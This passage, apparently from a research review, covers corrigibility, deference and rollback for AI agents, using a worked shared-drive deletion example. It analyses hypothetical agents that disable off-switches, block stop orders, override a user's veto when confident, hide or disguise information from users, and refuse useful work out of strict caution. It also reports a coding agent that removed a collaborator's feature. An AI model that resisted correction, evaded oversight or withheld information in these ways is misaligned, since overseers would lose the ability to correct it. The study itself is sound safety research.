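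*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) examines what happens when such a user is forced to choose. If the user gives space a weight of 0.55 on Monday and 0.45 on Tuesday, deleting everything scores 5.5 and wins on Monday, but scores 4.5 and loses on Tuesday. Benavoli and colleagues prove that choices of this kind make a rational person look like one who makes random errors. In their model, an agent that sees a person as error-prone and is certain of that person's preferences never benefits from deferring.

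Their remedy is to let people say that two options are incomparable and have the agent learn a separate utility for each concern. The agent then rules out an option only if another is better on every concern. They prove that, under this rule, deferring to a rational person is never worse than acting alone or doing nothing. However, forced choices don't always prevent deference, because an agent uncertain about the user's preferences may still defer to someone who seems error-prone.

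If the user is away, the agent can still use the rule to find improvements that need no trade-off. For example, removing exact duplicates frees space without making results harder to reproduce. But when options are incomparable, the agent in this model stays undecided and takes no action. Applied strictly, the rule would stop it from deleting temporary files that take up half the drive if doing so made the results even slightly harder to reproduce. A practical agent needs someone to set a tolerance for small losses.

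### How caution can go wrong

Worst-case rules depend heavily on which objectives the agent considers possible. Suppose the agent considers a third objective, under which the files are confidential and anyone can read the archive. If archiving has a payoff of −20 under this objective and deleting only the temporary files has a payoff of 2, maximin switches from archiving to deleting the temporary files, even if the new objective has a probability of one in a million. An equally far-fetched objective under which the temporary files are the valuable ones would change the minimax-regret choice. Ignoring improbable objectives, as Cohen and Hutter's agent does, prevents this, but it also removes protection against improbable disasters. Any rule that uses a short list of objectives also fails to account for objectives that nobody thought to include.

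Doing nothing also has effects. Suppose tonight's experiment will fail unless the agent deletes everything, because the archive is on the same disk, and the failure lowers the payoff of every other action by 8. Archiving then yields −6 under either objective, keeping the files yields −8 or −2, and deleting only the temporary files yields −3 or −7. Maximin still selects archiving, because its worst payoff is the highest of the four, while deleting everything could yield −10. Minimax regret now selects deleting everything, which has a largest regret of 8, compared with 13 or more for the alternatives. In Overman and Bayati's method, no action on this drive would qualify as a harmless baseline.

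Strict caution can stop useful work. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive to get coffee, because every drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett in which a learning agent that always assumed the worst did more harm than good.

### Practical middle courses

One option is to set a minimum acceptable payoff and maximise expected payoff among the actions that never fall below it. With a minimum of 0, the agent would delete only the temporary files, and with a minimum of 1.5 it would archive everything. The user has to decide how bad an outcome is tolerable, but the agent needs only rough probabilities to choose among the remaining actions.

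The agent can also list the steps that each plausible objective requires and carry out the ones they all share. On the shared drive, it could remove exact duplicates, clear caches and delete temporary files that no analysis reads. It could then prepare the remaining deletion without carrying it out, and leave a note that names the folders, mentions the manuscript draft and gives the user a single command to finish the job.

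Doing part of a task works only if the partial result is usable. Moving half of a project's files, for example, could break its scripts whichever objective turns out to be correct, so the agent should not start such a move unless it can finish it safely.

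## What can be saved when the user changes the instructions midway?

When a user revises the instructions partway through a task, most agent software only lets them choose between letting the agent finish the wrong task and stopping it and losing the progress. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) describes a third option, in which the agent takes in the revision while it works, undoes what no longer fits and keeps the rest.

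### Four classes of action

Their model treats a task as a stream of events. The agent acts, reasons and receives observations, and the user can insert a revision at any moment. These events change both what the agent knows and the state of the world. Software can always rewind the agent's knowledge by deleting the latest part of its context, the text that the model works from. Whether anyone can rewind the world depends on the action:

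- *Idempotent* actions, such as reading a file, leave the world as it was.
- *Reversible* actions have an exact inverse. An agent that creates a file can delete it again.
- *Compensable* actions have no exact inverse, but the agent can repair the result at a cost, for instance by cancelling a booking for a fee.
- *Irreversible* actions have no acceptable repair.

Formally, an action belongs to the idempotent class if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting the only copy of a dataset meets this condition, so it would fall in the harmless class. The condition should instead be that the action changes nothing.

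The central claim is that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". An irreversible action puts some outcomes out of reach of every later plan. If the revised instructions require one of those outcomes, no planner can satisfy them in full, however capable the model. This follows from the definitions, and economists found the same reason for keeping options open in the 1970s. In practice, designers can therefore make an agent more adaptable by changing its tools. For example, a booking service with free cancellation lets the agent undo a reservation, which a better planner cannot do without it.

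Zhai and colleagues also try to predict the losses from revisions using ρ, the share of a task's tools that are idempotent or reversible. They state that a run of n actions will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n actions with unavoidable losses. This doesn't follow, because an agent may seldom use the tools that are neither idempotent nor reversible, and a revision may not affect what it did with them.

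### Moving an event to another day

Suppose an agent is organising a workshop and has taken six steps when the user moves the event to another day. Cancelling the room costs €40. The caterer keeps the €300 deposit and will not transfer it to the new date.

| Step | Action | Class | What the rollback rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the budget | Idempotent | Keeps it |
| 2 | Create a draft plan | Reversible | Keeps it, even if it gives the old date |
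| 3 | Book a room | Compensable | Cancels it for €40 |
| 4 | Write the agenda | Reversible | Deletes it, even if it is still valid |
| 5 | Email the invitations | Compensable | Sends a correction |
| 6 | Pay the deposit | Irreversible | Cannot recover the €300 |

Under Zhai and colleagues' rule, the agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the revised instructions, which here is the room booking. It keeps everything before that step, undoes or repairs everything from it onwards, and cuts its context back to the same point. It then makes a new plan from the current state of the world. For the deposit, it has to use a fallback, such as telling the user the money is gone.

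The agent could have avoided the largest loss by paying the deposit later. If the caterer didn't need the money until Friday and the user changed the date on Thursday, waiting would have saved €300. With an estimated 10% chance of such a change, waiting would have saved €30 on average, so the agent should have waited unless the expected cost of losing the caterer was higher. The order of the other steps matters too. If the agent had written the agenda before booking the room, it would have kept the agenda under the rule.

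### Is the rollback point the best one?

Zhai and colleagues prove that their rollback point is optimal under three assumptions. Let k be the last step the agent keeps. The first assumption is that the steps up to k are acceptable if every compensable or irreversible action among them is still valid. The other two are that moving k earlier never reduces the cost of repairs or the amount of discarded work. If step b is the earliest conflict, k can be at most b − 1, and no earlier k has a lower total cost.

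The proof is also wrong that b − 1 is the only optimum, because the assumptions allow ties. If the step just before the conflict was a free look-up, cutting before that step would also be optimal.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem compares only plans that cut the history at a single point. In the workshop example, the agent could instead cancel the room, correct the invitations, change the date in the draft and leave the agenda alone. This has the same repair costs and discards less work. Under the rule, the agent would also cancel a later order of name badges with no date on them, then place the same order again. And because the search for conflicts skips reversible actions, the old date stays in the draft unless the agent notices it while replanning.

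*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a more selective method for agents that have relied on a false memory. The method traces which later steps depended on the memory, checks whether any have independent support, and repeats only the affected ones. It would also suit a changed date. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) instead trains a model to judge what a user's message affects, using examples such as new deadlines, corrected facts and unrelated side questions.

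Selective repair needs a reliable record of what depends on what. Suppose the agenda includes a speaker who is free only on the original day, but the agent never recorded that the agenda depends on the date. Selective repair would keep the faulty agenda, while a full rollback would at least make the agent rewrite it. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) points to a compromise from database research called Delete and Rederive, which removes everything a change might affect and then restores whatever still has support.

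### Tests with simulated tools

Zhai and colleagues tested their rule on three simulated jobs of 12 to 15 steps: planning an event, arranging travel, and writing and publishing a report. They did 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, including 144 for each method below. Another instance of a DeepSeek model scored from 1 to 5 how well each result met the revised instructions.

| Response to the revision | Quality | Steps discarded | Total steps | Tokens (thousands) |
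|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the revision from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 18.0 | 77.1 |
| Rollback rule | 3.07 | 0.78 | 27.6 | 136.8 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 30.2 | 116.6 |
| Continue with the new instructions, without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 | 28.2 | 137.0 |
| Ignore the revision | 1.99 | 0 | 22.9 | 110.0 |

The rule worked almost as well as a full restart, which discarded 14.6 times as many steps. That ratio is largely due to the test's design. The revision always came immediately after the first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted it, so the rule had about one step to discard, while a restart also discarded all the preparation. Zhai and colleagues varied the timing in a separate simulation without a real language model. When the revision came after all the compensable and irreversible actions, the rule discarded 2.10 steps and a restart discarded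 7.67, less than four times as many.

Discarding fewer steps also saved little work overall. The rule took only 2.6 fewer steps in total than a restart and used 17% more tokens. It may still be worthwhile when the steps a restart would discard are slow or expensive, but the results can't show this because the tools were simulated.

Whether it helped to undo earlier steps depended on the revision. When the user added a requirement, continuing scored 3.63 and the rule scored 3.60. When the user imposed a tighter limit, such as a lower budget, continuing scored 1.92 and the rule scored 2.72. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the rule scored 2.07, no better than ignoring the revision (2.08) and worse than restarting (2.48). Zhai and colleagues suggest that weaker models struggle to replan after a repair.

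The simulated tools all came with correct reversibility labels, but an agent using real services has to find out how reversible each action is.

### Classifying real tools

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools into five classes. The tools came from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside services. They added a class for effects that are hard to recover from, such as those that need another person's help to reverse. They labelled 62% of the tools as having no effect on the world and 21% as irreversible.

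An action counts as exactly restorable only if someone has saved the earlier state, the agent already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. This definition is stricter than the one in *Revisable by Design*. Zhai and colleagues call an email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, but Waghmare and Sufi call it irreversible because the recipients may already have read it. Whether the agent may send the workshop invitations without approval depends on which classification applies.

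Tool developers can already mark a tool as read-only or destructive. When Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their own classes, the result differed from the label they had assigned to the tool in 118 of 481 cases. An agent using the hints would have skipped approval for 20 tools that needed it according to the labels, and requested it for 41 that did not.

Nobody knows which set is more accurate. Waghmare and Sufi drafted their labels with AI assistance. Sufi later reviewed a sample, also with AI suggestions, and only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the original labels. Sufi put 67 of the other tools in a less reversible class and six in a more reversible one. Many of the differences came from unclear boundaries, such as whether to count a notification that someone else might see.

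A fixed label can also be wrong in a particular situation. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, let another writer change the file, and then restored the version from before the agent's edit. This erased the other writer's work in all eight tests. Merging the changes instead saved that work in all four cases where the edits were in separate paragraphs. When both had edited the same line, the merge procedure left the file unchanged for a person to resolve the conflict. Similarly, an agent can undo creating a database table by deleting it, but once a colleague has added a row, deleting the table also deletes that row.

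Asking for approval before every action that is hard to undo would interrupt users often. In a replay of recorded runs without attacks, a guard based on these classes would have requested approval at least once in 651 of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded.

### Planning the undo in advance

An agent can also check before acting whether it can undo the action. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a filter that searches for a sequence of steps that would reverse a proposed tool call. Domain experts list in advance which tools undo which others and how much is lost. The filter scores each undo step from 0 to 1, uses the lowest score for the whole sequence, and blocks the call if that score is below 0.80.

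In tests on simulated customer-service tasks, with six models in three domains, the filter raised the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations. In the airline tasks, the average score rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four models but fell for the two that had done best without the filter. In retail, the filter mostly lowered scores. It often blocked returns and exchanges, which are hard to reverse but may be what the customer asked for.

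Even the airline gains may have little to do with finding undo sequences. With one model, a version that blocked nearly every change raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Kang and colleagues had no labels showing which blocked calls were harmful or authorised, so they could not measure how often the filter was wrong.

Other systems let the agent act but prepare to undo what it did. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) records every tool call and pairs it with a tool that reverses it, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". If a step fails and neither a retry nor an alternative works, the system undoes the calls from last to first, so it cancels a booking only after cancelling whatever relied on it. A user's revision could trigger the same procedure. In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the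 third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the other two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of three with GPT-5.4.

If RAC finds no reversing tool, it treats the action as having no side effects, so it would treat the caterer's non-refundable deposit as harmless. Waghmare and Sufi use the safer default and treat an unrecognised action as irreversible.

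*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines saved copies of the agent's local files and running programs with recorded repairs for outside services. An agent that rewinds only its files can end up with a report that no longer matches the database it has changed. The system added only 1% to 3% to completion time in administration tasks. It also gives the agent an account of the attempt it has just undone, whereas Zhai and colleagues' rule deletes that attempt from the context.

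According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), restoring an agent to a saved state can repeat payments or messages unless the system records which ones have already gone out. All of the 2026 recovery systems it reviews still have to settle such effects with the outside service. Most research on long-running agents doesn't address the problem. Of the 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents* (2026), only 27 offered any way to roll back.

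### What current agents lose

In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well coding agents cope with changes during a task. They saved each agent's work partway through and continued it twice, once as before and once after a change. All 17 systems did worse after the change. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of the unchanged continuations and 25% of the changed ones. Only three of the 12 kinds of change concerned the user's requirements or feedback. The others altered things like the code, the tools or the available evidence, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of revised instructions.

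In some failures, the agent removed work it should have kept. In one case, a collaborator added a feature while GPT-5.6 Sol was fixing a fault. The agent used the feature at first and then removed it, and all 39 original tests still passed. When the change concerned effects outside the workspace, 13 of the 17 systems never succeeded in both continuations.

Agents also sometimes acknowledge a revision without acting on it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was comparing walking and driving times on a map when the user supplied a new starting point. The agent acknowledged the message but reported times from the old starting point, because it never changed the address in the form. A successful agent edited the address and recalculated the route.

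Starting over does not reliably help an agent when the user changes the goal. In *DynaRev*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) revised web agents' goals partway through 181 tasks, and the five models fully completed between 28% and 43% of them. Rewriting the instruction without resetting the browser improved the results, but resetting the browser made them worse.

Keeping earlier work requires rechecking it after each change. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, 11.4% of requirements that had passed their tests failed a later check. Even when an agent successfully repaired a single requirement, another stated requirement remained unmet 20.9% of the time. After moving the workshop's date, the agent should therefore recheck the room, the guest list and the budget, even though the user mentioned none of them.

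## Will the agent accept a correction of its goal?

A revision only helps if the agent acts on it. An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to resist revision, because it will stop pursuing that goal if it is shut down or given a new one. The earlier results on POWER suggest that many goals create this incentive. An agent is *corrigible* if it has no incentive to prevent or distort legitimate changes to its goal. Some researchers hope that uncertainty about the objective will make agents corrigible, while others design agents to accept changes separately from that uncertainty.

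### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. A robot can take an action immediately, bypassing the human, announce the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the human, but only the human knows whether the action is good.

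Suppose the action is deleting everything on the shared drive. In the game, being switched off is worth 0 under every objective, so we ignore the 6 that keeping the files was worth under θ2. Acting at once is worth 5, as in the original table. If the agent waits and leaves the user in control, the user allows the deletion under θ1 and vetoes it under θ2, so waiting is worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 = 7.5, which is 2.5 more than acting at once.

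Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. As with the value of information, this is because the agent learns from the human's decision whether the action is good or bad. It would learn nothing from a veto unrelated to the objective. If a fault switched the agent off at random half the time, for example, waiting would be worth only 2.5, and the agent would do better to disable the switch.

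Real users also make mistakes. If the user gives the wrong answer at rate e under either objective, waiting is worth

0.75 × 10(1 − e) − 0.25 × 10e = 7.5 − 10e.

Waiting is worth more than 5 only while e, the user's probability of being wrong, is below 0.25. If the agent is 99% sure of θ1, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10e, so the agent defers only while e is below 0.01. With these payoffs, the agent defers only if the user is less likely to be wrong than the agent is.

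Counting the veto as evidence doesn't change this. Suppose the agent is 99% sure of θ1, the user errs 5% of the time, and the user says "stop". Bayes' rule lowers the probability of θ1 to 0.84. Deletion still has an expected value of 6.8, so the agent carries on.

Sometimes an agent is right to refuse a correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. Designers also can't solve the problem of agents resisting correction by making them as uncertain as possible about their goals, because such agents would be of little use. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, this loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from.

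### Fully updated deference

The 99% case leads to an objection called the *problem of fully updated deference*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley, which developed the off-switch game. An uncertain agent defers because the user knows something it does not. Once the agent has learned all it can about the objective, it has no reason to defer and pursues whatever it believes the objective to be.

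The agent can also foresee this and resist correction earlier. Suppose the user errs 10% of the time, but the agent could block the veto, read the user's mail and folders that evening, and then err only 5% of the time. Waiting for the user is worth 6.5, while blocking the veto and investigating is worth 7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their model, in which the veto is the only source of information about the objective. They note that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

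If the agent's model of the user is right, the user gains from this, since 7 is more than 6.5. The objection matters most when every objective the agent considers is wrong. The 2022 article describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but is unsure which colour that is. It has a reason to learn about colours, but nothing it learns about them will make it give up the paperclips.

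The agent defers to the user only because the user's decisions depend on the objective, and it can learn about the objective from any behaviour that depends on it. If a designer tried to prevent this learning by making the user's behaviour uninformative, the user's vetoes would be uninformative too, and the agent would have no reason to defer to them.

Russell and colleagues' papers contain two partial replies. *The Off-Switch Game* notes in a footnote that an agent can know the objective perfectly and still lack a crucial fact. For example, it might know that the group wants to keep its data until the paper is out, but not that the journal asked for more analysis this morning. The user's veto then remains valuable, but only while the user knows things the agent can't find out. The other reply is that deference will fade, and that it should if the agent has a good enough model.

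### When is obedience worse than inference?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) develops this argument. In its model, a human gives an order at each step, and the robot either follows it or does something else. The robot infers the human's preferences from all the orders so far. The paper proves that a robot that chooses the best action under its current beliefs does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if the human is not perfectly rational. In the long run, it follows an order only when the order is the best action. Its advantage over an obedient robot is eventually larger when the human makes more errors, but it takes longer to learn that person's preferences.

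The proof assumes that the robot's model is correct. The robot will follow an order only if it is the best action under at least one objective the robot considers. If the model of the agent at the shared drive includes only disk space and file age, the agent will treat "keep the raw data" as a mistake, however often the user repeats it. In simulations, robots whose models left out relevant features obeyed too little and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the right model, and eventually still gained the full advantage. A designer who is unsure what matters to users should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

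Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the first. A robot with a suitable model and learning method would have obeyed nearly all of them. If the robot would have refused several, its model probably leaves something out, and it obeys from then on. The test improved the results of robots with missing features and did not hurt the others. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

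### Errors the agent can't detect

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers what happens when the agent's own code contains an error. In one example, the agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of cases, the code has a sign error, and the agent believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. That equals either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so nothing the agent learns about θ will make it choose the safe action. If θ is 1, the risky action is actually worth −50. The sign error and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, which lowers the average result by 2.5, more than the human could gain at best.

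The faulty agent will also ignore an order to shut down. Carey considers several repairs:

- *Make shutdown compulsory.* The human can recommend the safe action and switch off any agent that does something else. This raises the average to 0.9. But if the agent can take a route that avoids the switch, a faulty agent will take it.
- *Pay the agent a large reward for shutting down.* Agents without the error then shut down too, and nobody gains anything.
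- *Pay it what it would have earned by continuing.* This idea, called *utility indifference*, is meant to leave the agent with no preference about shutdown. In Carey's simple version, it works if avoiding the switch costs the agent a little, and fails if the agent gains a little, for example by putting the switch's parts to another use.

Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problems. If the agent at the shared drive gives θ2 a probability of zero, no veto can raise that probability. A less extreme prior can also cause them if the human can communicate only by acting, as with the block-building robot in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*.

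The test for missing features can also fail. Suppose the agent's software records both archiving and deleting as "remove". The user always archives during the first ten orders, so the agent correctly predicts "remove" each time, passes the test and starts deleting. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that would work even if the prior, the reward function and the list of actions were all wrong. The rest of the agent must also have no incentive to remove the module, and Carey leaves open how to achieve that.

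### If the user and the agent know different things

In the off-switch game, the agent knows nothing that the user doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one example, an agent has code that will delete some files on the user's computer. The user knows whether the operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the agent knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

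| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always waits, the user should approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits when the code is modern. So even though the agent shares the user's goal and the user makes no mistakes, the agent acts without asking half the time in the best plan.

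If the agent could tell the user which code it had, the user could decide correctly in every case, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that always deferring is optimal if the user already knows everything relevant that the agent knows, or if the agent can tell the user all of it.

Smaller improvements can make the agent defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the agent should always wait if the user sees only the first digit. If the user sees the whole number, the best achievable average rises from 1 to 1.33, but only if the agent runs one type of code without asking. Giving the agent one more possible message can change it from always waiting to almost never waiting. So we can't judge whether an agent shares the user's goal by how often it defers. These results assume a single decision, a rational user and no penalty for asking.

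A user also needs to see what is happening in order to correct it. In the partially observable assistance games mentioned at the start, Emmons and colleagues found three reasons why an agent that shares the user's goal might hide information:

- *To pass on what it knows.* A user asks for a list of software versions to install. The agent knows which are incompatible with the rest of the system but can't say so, so it removes them from the list. This reason disappears if the agent can simply tell the user.
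- *To learn what the user wants.* A user chooses between two similar computers. The agent disguises one as a different type to see which type the user prefers, because it will later have to choose for the user. It has no need to do this if the user can state the preference.
- *To prevent mistakes.* One of two command options is worth nothing and the other is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual gives the exact values, while a summary says only which option is better. If the user errs more often when the difference in value looks small, the summary can lead to better choices. In one version of the example, the user gets 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

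Better communication doesn't remove the third reason, because neither side in that example has any private information. Emmons and colleagues use the word "interference" rather than "deception" because a user who knows the agent's policy can still form accurate, though less certain, beliefs about the world. A user who doesn't know that the agent is filtering the list might conclude that the missing versions don't exist.

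### The original criteria for corrigibility

Soares and colleagues introduced the term in a 2015 paper called *Corrigibility*. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes their definition of a corrigible system, which "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates their five criteria:

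1. The agent shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button.
2. It does not stop people from pressing the button.
3. It does not press the button itself or cause anyone to press it.
4. Any agents it creates also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The second and third criteria are hard to satisfy together. If the reward for shutdown is too low, the agent tries to stop the button from being pressed, and if it is too high, the agent tries to get the button pressed. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best that Soares and colleagues achieved was an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. The criteria also don't directly address whether the agent may influence what the user comes to want.

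### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a way to turn almost any goal into a corrigible one. The method has three parts:

1. Give the agent a free option to refuse any update to its goal. It then has no reason to spend effort on other ways of preventing updates.
2. Reward each action, at the moment the agent chooses it, with the total the agent would expect to earn under its original goal if it took that action and refused updates. The agent receives this amount whether or not it actually refuses, and it cares only about this immediate reward.
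3. Add a small bonus, δ, for accepting updates.

Suppose the agent's only goal is to free up space. Deleting the files is worth 10, and there is a 50% chance that the user will send a stop order before the deletion begins. The agent could block the user's messages first, but the delay would lower the value to 9. Let δ be 0.1.

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
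|---|---|---|
| Delete, refuse a stop order | 10 | 10 |
| Delete, accept a stop order | 5 | 10.1 |
| Block messages first, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Block messages first, accept | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the agent refuses to stop, or blocks the messages if it has no way to refuse. After the transformation, its best choice is to delete the files but stop if ordered to. It has no reason to provoke a stop order, because it gets the bonus for being willing to stop, whether or not an order arrives.

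Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible if the original goal places no value on which goal the agent has. Until someone requests an update, the agent also performs as well as it would under the original goal, provided that outcomes depend on what it does and not on which goal it holds. This condition fails if people cooperate more readily with a corrigible agent, though that would probably help the agent. An extension covers agents that the agent creates, but it requires a list of the actions that would create an incorrigible one.

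Hudson tested the method in two gridworlds. In the first, an agent had to cross tiles that might shut it down. One tile represented the official shutdown channel and the other an unofficial one, and the agent could press a button to disable either. Hudson wanted it to disable only the unofficial tile. Agents trained with the transformation usually did. Agents with ordinary training, with extra rewards for updates, or with a hard-coded rule to accept official updates almost never did.

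In the second, an agent earned rewards for picking fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update that made it pick only ripe fruit. The transformation came closest to the intended behaviour. A large reward for updates worked almost as well, but the agent often ignored ripe fruit beside it and went looking for supervised fruit to get updated. Hudson also found that language models instructed to pursue a transformed goal tried to evade oversight much less often.

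The method has a weakness similar to the one Carey found in utility indifference. Suppose that closing the messaging program frees memory and speeds up the deletion, so that blocking messages is worth 10.2 instead of 9. The transformed agent will close the program to help with the task, and the user's stop order won't reach it, even though the agent wasn't trying to avoid the order. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent a shutdown as a side effect, and says that blocking updates must always leave the agent at least slightly worse off.

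The transformed agent also doesn't prepare for revisions. Its reward is calculated as if its goal will stay the same, so it doesn't value keeping files that only a revised goal would need. It will accept a new instruction to save the raw data, but it may have already deleted the data. Hudson suggests combining the method with measures that make agents more cautious, such as attainable utility preservation.

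### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi instead gives the agent five separate scores, in order of priority:

1. *Deference:* +1 for waiting for the human's decision, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off.
2. *Access to the switch:* a penalty for changing the probability that the switch works.
3. *Truthfulness:* +1 if everything the agent says is true, −1 otherwise.
4. *Low impact:* a version of attainable utility preservation for agents that see only part of the world.
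5. *The task:* the ordinary reward.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights far enough apart that task success can never make up for a safety violation. For example, if the only scores were deference and the task, with a task weight of 1 and task rewards from −10 to 10, acting alone could gain at most 20 and would lose twice the deference weight. Any deference weight above 10 would therefore make the agent wait.

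The second score addresses the messaging example, because closing the program would make a stop order less likely to work. Nayebi's agent also waits regardless of what it and the user each know. In Garber and colleagues' example, waiting in silence would lower the average from 1.75 to 1, but an agent that truthfully described the code while it waited would raise it to 2. However, the truthfulness score alone would not stop an agent from withholding information, because an agent that says nothing tells no lies.

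Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, this design satisfies every criterion except the one about creating other agents. A second theorem covers that criterion and longer tasks. If the agent has to learn the scores and gets them slightly wrong, the probability of a violation stays below a limit that shrinks with the error. But no general procedure can determine whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever violate the criteria. An efficient check is possible only over a limited number of steps.

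Nayebi also proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five criteria in every environment where the agent can tamper with its own reward and some catastrophes look harmless to it. This doesn't contradict Hudson's result, because Nayebi's proof applies to agents that optimize for future rewards, while Hudson's agent optimizes only for the immediate one.

Nayebi shows that a corrigible agent can do harm on average and that a beneficial one can resist correction. To guarantee that people benefit on average, Nayebi has to assume that they switch the agent off whenever their information suggests that would be better, and that switching it off does no harm on average. An agent that strictly follows the ranking would also wait for approval before every action, so it would get little done overnight.

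### How the approaches compare

| Approach | What it assumes | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the objective | The agent considers the true objective possible, and the user errs less often than the agent | The agent becomes confident in a wrong objective, or can learn without the user |
| Obedience until the model passes a test | The agent can distinguish the actions that matter to the user | The same error affects both the model and the test |
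| Corrigibility transformation | Refusing is free, predictions are accurate, and the agent cares only about immediate reward | Blocking updates helps with the task, or the harm occurs before an update |
| Ranked objectives | The agent can measure deference, access to the switch, truthfulness and impact | The measurements are wrong, the user is careless, or someone modifies the agent |

The approaches differ most clearly when the user tells a confident agent to stop. The uncertain agent keeps deleting files if it is 99% sure that it should and the user errs 5% of the time. An agent with a transformed goal or ranked objectives stops, even if the user is wrong.

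An agent that is uncertain about its objective has an advantage when the user says nothing. An agent whose transformed goal is simply to free up space has no reason to ask about the raw data, and it can destroy the data while remaining perfectly corrigible. Hudson's method applies to almost any goal, so a designer could in principle use it on an uncertain agent. That agent would have a reason to ask before deleting the data, and it would also accept a change to its list of possible objectives. Hudson's experiments did not test this combination.

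## What if the user has not yet formed the goal?

In the models described so far, the user knows θ and the agent does not. But a user who has never thought about the raw data may not have an objective for it yet. The agent's questions and the options it shows may then help determine what the user comes to want.

### Preferences formed while choosing

In his classic 1995 article *The Construction of Preference*, Paul Slovic argues that people often work out their preferences while choosing, instead of recalling ones they already had. Kanwal and Tran review the evidence in *Constructive Alignment* (2026). People express different preferences depending on whether a researcher asks them to choose, rate or price the options. They favour a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read the equivalent death rate. Choosing can also change what people want. Afterwards,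 they tend to value the option they picked more and the one they rejected less, especially if their initial preferences were weak.

Framing effects are compatible with a fixed θ, because the agent's user model could account for "May I free up some space?" getting more approvals than "May I delete last year's data?" A user who had no view until the agent asked poses a deeper problem. This user forms the objective by answering, so the answer isn't evidence of an earlier one. That breaks the assumption in the value-of-information calculations that asking changes only what the agent knows.

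### Helping users find out what they want

In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) train language models to help users who have not yet formed their goal. In their example, someone asks for a personal essay with "a unique tone" but doesn't know what kind of tone when asked. The person realises that the essay should be revealing but restrained only after seeing one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant.

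Kim and colleagues' simulated user has a tree of requirements that runs from vague to specific, such as "an animal", "a pet" and "a cat". The user can state only the requirements they have already discovered. They discover the next one down when the assistant asks about it specifically or shows something that satisfies it. Near misses can also accumulate until the user discovers the requirement, an idea for which Kim and colleagues cite Slovic. After each turn, the assistant's reward is the number of newly discovered requirements minus a penalty of at most 1 for a long response.

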